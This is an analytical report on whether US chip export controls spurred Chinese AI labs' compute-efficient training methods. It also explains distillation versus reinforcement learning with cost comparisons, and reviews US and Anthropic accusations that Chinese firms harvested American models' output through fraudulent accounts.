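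DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came close to saying that scarcity caused the savings, according to a transcript of a 2026 investor meeting that Momentum Works translated. In it, he said that American companies don't develop the ability to cut costs "because they don't have to do it". Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* noted that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. Liang also had a reason to present low costs to investors as a lasting advantage.

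Tech Jacks Solutions quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, as finding that Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". In the quoted passage, the commission describes a shortage and efficiency but does not say that one caused the other.

Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. He said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster, but he was talking mainly about rival chipmakers. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that he praised China's "super-fast" innovation but credited it to the country's researchers, developers and entrepreneurs.

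Economists call the idea that scarcity prompts savings induced innovation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes an opposing force, the larger market for inventions used with an abundant input. For example, a method that saves 10% of compute frees 10,000 chips for a company with 100,000, but only 1,000 for a company with 10,000. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a chip shortage leads to more chip-saving inventions.

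### Timing

The timing of the savings doesn't show whether the export controls caused them. The savings came after the controls took effect, but so did reasoning models. Most of the RL algorithms date from 2025, after o1 and R1 had given every developer a reason to work on them.

The shortage also began later than the controls. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia could legally sell A800s and H800s to China for about a year, until October 2023, and that its disclosed sales there in that period exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek also had 10,000 A100s from before the controls. It introduced GRPO in February 2024, four months after the rules tightened, so it probably did much of the work before any serious shortage.

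Efficiency was also improving everywhere. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for twelve years. From October 2022 to the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 is 26 months. At that rate, a laboratory that merely kept pace would have cut its compute needs by a factor of

2^(26/8) ≈ 9.5.

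A large saving since 2022 is therefore not evidence for the claim unless it exceeds what laboratories with plenty of chips achieved.

In mid-2024, Liang thought Chinese laboratories were behind on this measure. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he estimated that even the best of them needed twice as much compute as the international leaders because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. By that estimate, after 21 months of controls, they needed four times as much compute for the same result.

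A later estimate is more favourable. Azhar and Petrovic, whose account of visits to 14 Chinese laboratories appears in Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), estimated that the laboratories got four to seven times as much capability per unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict. They reasoned that China, with an eighth of America's compute, should have been more than two years behind, but it was only six to eight months behind. They attributed the difference to the scarcity of chips.

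But a scaling law holds methods fixed. At RAND's rate, ordinary progress in any country would produce a four- to sevenfold improvement over a fixed law in 16 to 22 months. Some of the difference could also come from training on American models' output, or from chips missing from the count. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is about a million H100s if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. In the leaked minutes, Liang estimated that China was one to two years behind with a twentieth of the compute.

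### Stated reasons and restricted features

Researchers' explanations give the claim some support. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger capabilities from limited resources. One result was multi-head latent attention (MLA), which cut the memory needed for attention to 5–13% of the usual amount. However, Liang said that MLA began when a young researcher reviewed how attention designs had evolved and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work.

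The papers on RL mostly describe problems that a developer would have with any number of chips. DeepSeek wanted to avoid training a critic, MiniMax found that clipping removed important words, and Alibaba was trying to stop its runs from collapsing. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* says the new attention design is needed because computation grows rapidly with the length of the text, and it doesn't mention export controls. Chinese companies may prefer not to discuss the controls in technical papers, so the omission is only weak evidence that scarcity didn't cause the savings.

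Savings aimed at what the controls restricted would be better evidence. The H800's main handicap was that chips in the same server exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training because these links were too slow, so this choice was clearly a response to the controls.

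The RL algorithms don't fit this pattern. GRPO saves memory, but an H800 has as much memory as an H100. DAPO, CISPO and GSPO change how a model learns from its rollouts, which is unrelated to the speed of the links between chips.

The controls have also affected DeepSeek's more recent work. ChinaTalk's article on *DeepSeek-V4* quotes a Chinese technology blogger who said that V4 was designed throughout for domestic chips and that the struggle over compute forced DeepSeek to create it. DeepSeek wrote much of V4's low-level software in a language that can be compiled for different makers' chips, and ran one of its main components on Huawei chips.

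This work helps DeepSeek replace Nvidia's chips, which is different from needing less compute. It also took up research time. According to reporting that ChinaTalk translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, moving the training software to Huawei chips helped delay V4, and DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to new chips.

### What developers with plenty of chips did

If scarcity caused these methods, developers with plenty of chips should have produced fewer of them, but such developers also produced GRPO's central idea. In 2019, three years before the controls, Wouter Kool and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam published a method that scores each sample against the average of the others, without a critic. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere applied it to language models in February 2024, the same month that DeepSeek introduced GRPO. DeepSeek might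 well have developed GRPO even without the controls.

American companies also have strong reasons to save compute, since a company that needs less for one model can train a better one or serve more customers. RAND cites smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku as products of this incentive, and the steep fall in OpenAI's price for a fixed test score also suggests that American companies are saving compute.

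Nobody can compare the rates directly, because the leading American companies publish few of their training methods. A count of published algorithms would make Chinese laboratories look more inventive even if American ones had found the same methods and kept them secret.

RAND also argues that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. This is a weak argument against the narrower claim that a shortage pushes researchers towards efficiency, because they could become more efficient and still be behind overall. RAND's better objection is that a shortage limits the experiments researchers use to discover and test new methods. This kind of development took most of the RL compute for Olmo 3.

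In the leaked minutes, Liang said that free exploration needs ideas and very few chips. But in the fuller Chinese record, Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he also said that less compute means fewer experiments, which holds back the development of talent as well. A small team can come up with an idea like GRPO using little compute, but it needs far more to find out whether the idea still works in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

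The controls are not the only cause of the shortage either. ChinaTalk's article on V4 describes Chinese funding for AI as orders of magnitude smaller than American funding, so many Chinese laboratories would have had to economise even without the controls. DeepSeek was an exception in 2024, when Liang said that its problem was chip bans, not money. In 2026 he said that so few chips were available at a reasonable price that DeepSeek's purchasing team would do exceptionally well to spend 20 billion yuan on them in a year. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports Liang's remark that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

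### Whether a true claim would count against the controls

Suppose the claim is true. Imagine a Chinese and an American developer that would have had equal compute and equal methods, and controls that cut the Chinese developer's compute to a quarter. The shortage then leads it to a more efficient method. Multiplying its remaining compute by the saving gives its effective compute:

| Saving caused by the shortage | Effective compute, compared with no controls | Compared with the American rival, if the method stays secret | Compared with the American rival, if the rival adopts it |
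|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Twofold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Eightfold | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |

The controls increase the Chinese developer's effective compute only if the saving is more than fourfold. To get ahead of its rival, the developer must also keep the method secret. The table assumes that the method works equally well with any amount of compute. This favors the claim that the controls helped the developer, since several of the RL methods added little to an already strong recipe. The table should count only savings that would not have happened without the controls.

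RAND suggests that an American company may already have found the same method privately. In that case, the company learns nothing new from the publication, and the Chinese developer catches up on methods while falling behind on chips.

Published methods do reach better-supplied developers. MiniMax's reached Meta, and ChinaTalk's 2024 article mentions a former OpenAI employee who applied DeepSeek-V2's training setup to his own models. Methods also spread within China, where MLA came into general use within a year, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek benefits from others' work too, and for V4 it used Muon, a training method that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot AI later adapted for larger models.

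This exchange may become less open. DeepSeek released V4 under a very permissive licence, but ChinaTalk described that as an exception to Chinese laboratories' recent move away from open source. If those laboratories also stop publishing their methods, the column for secret methods will become more relevant.

RAND and Anthropic's Dario Amodei reached the opposite conclusion to Brookings. RAND argued that companies with more chips can use the same discoveries to train even more powerful models. Amodei wrote after R1's release that the controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the question, as Nvidia does.

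Even after rivals adopt the same saving, the Chinese developer in the table with a twofold saving has twice the effective compute it would have had with the shortage alone. That matters if the concern is what its models can do rather than who leads. Brookings also argues that China will eventually make its own leading chips and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. But if the methods are public, its rivals would lack only the new chips.

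The argument for induced innovation is therefore stronger for chips than for algorithms, because American companies can copy a published algorithm, while a Chinese chip industry would permanently weaken the controls. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who wants the existing controls properly enforced, told Fortune that the controls had already put China "on high alert" about the strategic importance of chips.

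More efficient methods have not yet ended the shortage. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek began capping free users' daily use and cutting off long conversations in November 2026 to save compute. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays the same month, after the new American rule on overseas data centres.

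## Training on another model's reasoning instead of running reinforcement learning

A developer short of chips can also train its model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. In a comparison by Alibaba, distillation improved a small model more than RL did and took a tenth of the GPU-hours. But someone has to train the teacher first, usually with RL, and most students end up somewhat weaker than their teachers. To go further, a developer has to run RL itself.

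### Fine-tuning on finished traces

In the simpler form of distillation, the developer has the teacher model attempt a large set of problems, usually several times each, and keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. It then fine-tunes the student model on these reasoning traces, raising the probability that the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so any model with visible reasoning can be the teacher.

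When it released R1, DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 samples it had used to fine-tune R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Each smaller model went through the data two or three times and received no RL. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1.

The method has a weakness called exposure bias. The student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. When it later writes its own solution, an early mistake can lead to a situation that none of the teacher's traces cover, and the student hasn't been trained to recover from it.

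### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the text. The student attempts a problem, as in RL. The teacher then processes the attempt without generating any text, and computes a probability for each possible next token at every position. The training software adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the updated student makes new attempts.

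The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position it is

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the teacher's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. In words, it is the average amount by which the student's log-probability exceeds the teacher's, over the tokens the student would write. It is zero when the two models agree completely.

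Suppose only two words could come next. The student gives "Therefore" a probability of 80% and "Wait" 20%, while the teacher gives them 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33.

The version of the method that needs the least compute calculates feedback only for the token the student wrote. If that token was "Wait", the feedback is ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10, and training makes the word more likely. If it was "Therefore", the feedback is ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, and training makes it less likely. Developers can use these numbers as advantages in ordinary RL software. Unlike in GRPO, each token has its own advantage, so a long rollout can supply far more than one bit.

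The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's tokens. Fine-tuning on finished traces in effect minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's tokens. Reverse KL penalises the student heavily for producing text to which the teacher assigns very low probability, but only lightly for leaving out alternatives the teacher would also have produced.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* classifies the methods by whose text the student trains on and how dense the feedback is. The last column of this table adds what the developer needs from a teacher.

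| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback | Needed from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces | Teacher | At every token | Text |
| RL | Student | Usually once per rollout | Nothing |
| On-policy distillation | Student | At every token | Probabilities for the student's text |

### Access to the teacher's probabilities

The formula uses the teacher's probabilities, *q*(*v*), which a developer can't calculate from the teacher's text alone. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom provide these probabilities for text that another model wrote. The standard formula also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't. On-policy distillation therefore works best when the developer owns the teacher or can download it. A developer that wants to learn from a rival's closed model generally has to fine-tune on the text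 it returns.

The number of teacher probabilities a developer needs depends on the version of on-policy distillation. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. Using only the token the student model wrote requires one teacher probability per position but gives limited guidance. Using the full vocabulary gives complete guidance but means comparing 151,646 tokens at every position for Qwen3 models. A common compromise uses only a few likely tokens, which biases the result because it ignores the rest.

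Meng and colleagues corrected this bias by adding the written token whenever it fell outside the student's sixteen most likely ones. Their teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, averaged 47.7% on seven maths tests. A 4-billion-parameter student started at 21.8% and reached 40.7% using the written token alone and 45.1% using the corrected method.

The extra scoring takes little time compared with generating rollouts, at least for small teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher. Scoring with three models totaling 16 billion parameters made the step 20% longer. If scoring time is proportional to model size, scoring with the single teacher took less than a tenth of the step.

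### Distillation and RL on the same model

DeepSeek made an early direct comparison in January 2025. It ran RL on the Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 steps and separately fine-tuned the same base on its 800,000 samples. The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained one on every test: 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024, 62.1% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench.

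RL methods have improved since this result, but DAPO only raised the RL score on the same base model and exam to 50%, so a poor algorithm explains little of the gap. More likely, a smaller model seldom finds good long reasoning by itself, which leaves RL with little to reward. DeepSeek's first RL experiments, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

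Alibaba's comparison, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), also measured cost. The company first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on teachers' output. It then continued from that point in two ways, using only maths and coding problems:

| | Starting point | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
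| LiveCodeBench | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Alibaba also concluded that distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems the model could solve. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise in pass@64 amounts to one extra problem out of 30. The difference in single-attempt scores is much more convincing. But the GPU-hours cover only the last stage of training and leave out the RL that produced the teacher. Alibaba could spread that compute over six smaller Qwen3 models trained by distillation, whereas a developer with one model to train and no teacher available would save nothing.

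Thinking Machines later repeated Alibaba's recipe, also with a fraction of the compute RL would have taken. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a larger saving second-hand, with one variant of on-policy distillation matching GRPO on 50 to 100 times less compute. That variant took 7 to 10 times fewer training steps, so the rest of the saving came from shorter texts and smaller batches. GRPO might also have needed less compute with smaller batches, so a tenfold saving is a better rule of thumb.

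### How much data a student needs

Some student models need very few reasoning traces. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 samples and trained on just 1,000 of them. The first version used traces from Google's Gemini, and the second, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *s1* also cut off or extended the model's reasoning to control its length, so some of the benefit came from inference compute.

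A thousand examples can't contain much new mathematics. They probably teach a model to reason at length and check its work, using what it already learned in pretraining. A small data set should therefore work well on a strong base model and badly on one that lacks the underlying knowledge.

Recent recipes often use a moderate number of traces to prepare the student for on-policy distillation. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) starts with 20,000 solutions from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning traces. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then generates four rollouts for each of 50,000 prompts. The total of 200,000 rollouts is about 4% of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Z.ai and Xiaomi have also adopted on-policy distillation for their GLM-5 and MiMo models.

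### A worked cost comparison

Comparing DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models shows where the savings come from. The distilled model's data set has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. The other model's RL run had at least 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each, or at least 5.12 million rollouts. If these averaged 10,000 tokens, the assumption used above for R1-Zero, the model generated at least 51 billion tokens.

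The table gives both in operations, again counting two per active parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on. The teacher has 37 billion active parameters and the student has 32 billion.

| | Distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 4.3 billion | 51 billion |
| Operations to generate them | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to train the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
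| Total operations | 2.0–2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² |

The RL run generated twelve times as many tokens but used only five to seven times as many operations, because the distilled model made two or three passes over its training data. In GPU-hours the ratio is probably closer to twelve, because generation uses chips inefficiently.

The figures for distillation are too low in one respect, because they leave out the teacher's rejected attempts. If DeepSeek rejected three of every four attempts, the teacher generated 17 billion tokens to produce the data set, a third of the RL total. If the RL rollouts were also only as long as the samples in the data set, the RL run generated 27 billion tokens. Even under both assumptions, distillation took less compute than RL, and it produced the better model.

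The largest omission is the compute used to train the teacher model. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 28 times as many GPU-hours as creating the fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek had to pay for both. A company that trains on another company's reasoning traces doesn't pay for the teacher's RL, and if it buys the traces through an online service, it doesn't need chips to generate them.

### How DeepSeek combines specialists

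DeepSeek also distils from its own models, to combine skills it has trained separately. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a model trained on data from V3.2's six specialists scored only slightly below them, and further RL closed the gap. Because the student and the specialists started from the same base model, this comparison is better than most for measuring how much performance distillation loses when the student is no smaller than its teacher.

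In that final RL stage, DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness together, because training on them one after another can make a model forget earlier skills.

For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The student writes an attempt and training minimises

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *D*(student ‖ specialist *i*),

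where *D* is the reverse KL divergence and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to each specialist. The aim is for the student to follow the maths specialist on maths problems and the coding specialist on coding problems. DeepSeek argues that this avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed RL, or from averaging the specialists' parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that scoring only the written token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so DeepSeek compared probabilities across the full vocabulary. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities for every token from every teacher would have taken too much space, so DeepSeek stored each teacher's final internal state for each token and recalculated the probabilities when needed. It kept the teachers' parameters in central storage and loaded them as required.

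However, DeepSeek still trained every specialist with fine-tuning and then GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers. V4's method therefore replaces RL only in the last step, which combines the specialists' skills. The specialists first had to learn those skills through RL, so a developer with too few chips for that would have had no such skills to combine.

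### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A teacher model with higher test scores doesn't always produce a better student. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In some runs, the teacher was a model of the same size that other developers had improved with RL. In others, it was the next larger DeepSeek model. The larger teachers had higher test scores, but their students barely improved, while students of the RL-trained teachers improved substantially.

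The difference lay partly in whether the corrections reinforced each other. Each token's feedback pushes the student's parameters in some direction, and Hong and colleagues measured the coherence of these pushes as

*C* = |average push|² / average of |push|².

If every push has the same size and direction, *C* is 1. If half of them point the opposite way, they cancel out and *C* is 0. A student's predictions can therefore differ greatly from its teacher's at many tokens, yet training on them may hardly change the student.

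The strongest corrections from the RL-trained teachers were often at the start of a sentence, which sets the next step in the reasoning, while those from the larger teachers fell more often on numbers and technical details in the middle. It may be easier for a small student to learn when to check its work than to learn calculations that a larger model does well.

On-policy distillation can also make weak students worse. A correction may bring the student closer to the teacher at one token while making it more likely to start a line of reasoning that it can't finish. Its next attempts then contain more confused text, on which the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the teacher's traces first could prevent this. The fine-tuning barely raised scores by itself, but on-policy distillation then produced large gains for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.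 This supports the two-stage order that Alibaba used for Qwen3 and, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), kept for its models that handle images and text.

These results make training on another model's reasoning a less straightforward option for a developer short of chips. The best teachers in the study were RL-trained models of the same size as the student, so someone had already run RL at that scale.

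### What students fail to learn

Companies can limit fine-tuning on their models' reasoning traces by hiding them, as OpenAI has done since o1. A developer can still train a student model on final answers or summaries of the reasoning, but these contain few of the false starts and checks that make long reasoning effective. The developer then has to reconstruct those steps or use RL to find them.

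Even with full access, students usually trail their teachers. Alibaba used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B to teach its smaller models:

| Test | Qwen3-8B (student) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0% | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 72.9% | 81.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.0% | 68.4% | 71.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5% | 65.7% | 70.7% |

Much of this gap probably comes from model size. Meng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student closed 90% of the distance to its teacher, but a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with the same teacher and method closed only 37%.

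Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in real use. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, though it gave no data. In Alibaba's tables, R1 scored about 10 points lower on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, than on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 dropped 23 points, from 72.6% to 49.6%, while Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, dropped only 10. Each exam has just 30 problems, but chance is an unlikely explanation because R1's 14-billion-parameter student had a similar drop of 25 points. Qwen3-8B, which was also distilled, dropped only 9, which suggests that the weakness comes from particular recipes rather than from distillation in general.

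Agent tasks are harder to distil because the text depends on the outside world. A recorded trace contains the error messages and files that the teacher's commands produced. If the student gives a different command, the trace doesn't contain the result, so on-policy distillation needs a working environment just as RL does. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2's agent training. Distillation can use a teacher's probabilities instead of the reward, but it still needs the environments and the time to run long tasks.

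For short tasks, finished traces and corrections seem to be enough. Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% on a test of calling software tools, close to Qwen3-235B's 70.8%. This is weak evidence about jobs that last for hours, where small mistakes add up.

### Passing the teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to outperform it, but RL after distillation can improve the student further. DeepSeek did not use RL on the models it distilled from R1, but noted that adding it could improve them substantially.

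A small set of reasoning traces from a weaker model was enough to prepare Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models for RL. The company first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B on traces from QwQ-32B, which scored 79.5% on AIME 2024. After RL for reasoning, Qwen3-32B passed its teacher with a score of 83.8%. Part of the improvement must come from its newer base model, and Alibaba deliberately kept the fine-tuning stage short to leave room for exploration during RL.

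Some researchers are trying to train students that outperform their teachers without another RL run. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, ideally the teacher before RL, and pushes the student further in the direction of the difference. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* similarly compares small models before and after RL to guide a larger student. If this works for leading models, a developer could run RL on a small model and transfer the improvement to a large one, which would use much less compute. But the method can transfer only what the small model learned from RL, and small models often learn less from RL than large ones do.

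DeepSeek concluded in January 2025 that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human-level intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Even where RL is still needed, distillation can shorten it. Qwen3-235B started its RL for reasoning at 70.1% on AIME 2024 and reached 85.1% in 170 steps, using 3,995 problems. R1-Zero started from a far lower score and needed thousands of steps to reach 70%.

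## Chinese developers' use of American models' output

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have trained models on the output of American ones, but much weaker evidence on how much of their progress this explains. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can count the queries sent to its Claude models but can't directly measure how much the answers improved a rival's model.

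### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said it had detected new, disguised attempts to collect its models' output.

Copying reasoning traces can't explain all of DeepSeek's early success. R1-Zero improved through RL alone, without fine-tuning on any model's traces. Its base model could still have learned from text on web pages that OpenAI's models had generated, and the main R1 model was fine-tuned, a step where another model's traces would have been useful.

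Later that month, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Its second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers seven Chinese developers. The table compares the number of exchanges with the 5.3 million rollouts on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

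| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Multiple of R1-Zero's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | 0.03 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 0.6 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million | 2.5 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | 0.08 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | 28 |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 4.3 |
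| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 2.3 |

According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers, giving a total of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two figures are compatible if most of the traffic came after 5 June. The remaining exchanges, at least 122 million, would then have averaged about 2.2 million a day until the end of July, below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported.

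Anthropic is well placed to know how many requests it received and what they contained, but its attribution of them to particular companies is harder to check. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

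The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the amount of training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its RL environments and other software, which is closer to using an assistant than to distillation. But the table leaves out transcripts that some developers bought from resellers.

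### The US government's accusation

In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, WYSU (2026) reported. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026), the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core -- not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, and that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies listed the American models each company had targeted,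 according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies' figures are surprisingly low for such a strong claim. According to MeriTalk, they counted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. The Allen Institute's fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 alone contained 20 billion tokens, and Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in three months. The agencies' wording may be loose, but these totals don't show that distillation is the core of anyone's strategy.

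China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, and said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Calling distillation normal defends the practice more than it denies that Chinese companies query American models. In July, Beijing had itself accused American companies of training on Chinese examples.

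### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Chinese sources also describe the practice. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne carried the review as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies then built software to automate the process and hired people to prepare the training material.

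In one of the clearest examples, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appealed to developers short of compute because they could use one expensive query repeatedly.

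Two other papers describe narrower uses. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, which helped train a smaller model to write such plans. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

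These documents are valuable because many were written by the people who did the work, who had no reason to support an American accusation. But they contain little information about the leading Chinese models. The examples involve smaller models or further training of an existing one, and companies have good reasons not to publish their flagship models' full training data. Three hundred documents can show that the practice is common, but not what share of developers rely on it or how much it improved their models.

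The review also gives limited support to the claim about the Chinese government. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

### Comparing the queries with an RL run

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, independently estimated that the exchanges Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax by February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, they contained about 53 billion in total, so the two companies collected roughly three to eight times as much text as that RL run generated.

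On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times as many as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Alibaba probably discarded much of this data, used some in an earlier stage of training, or used many of the exchanges for other work.

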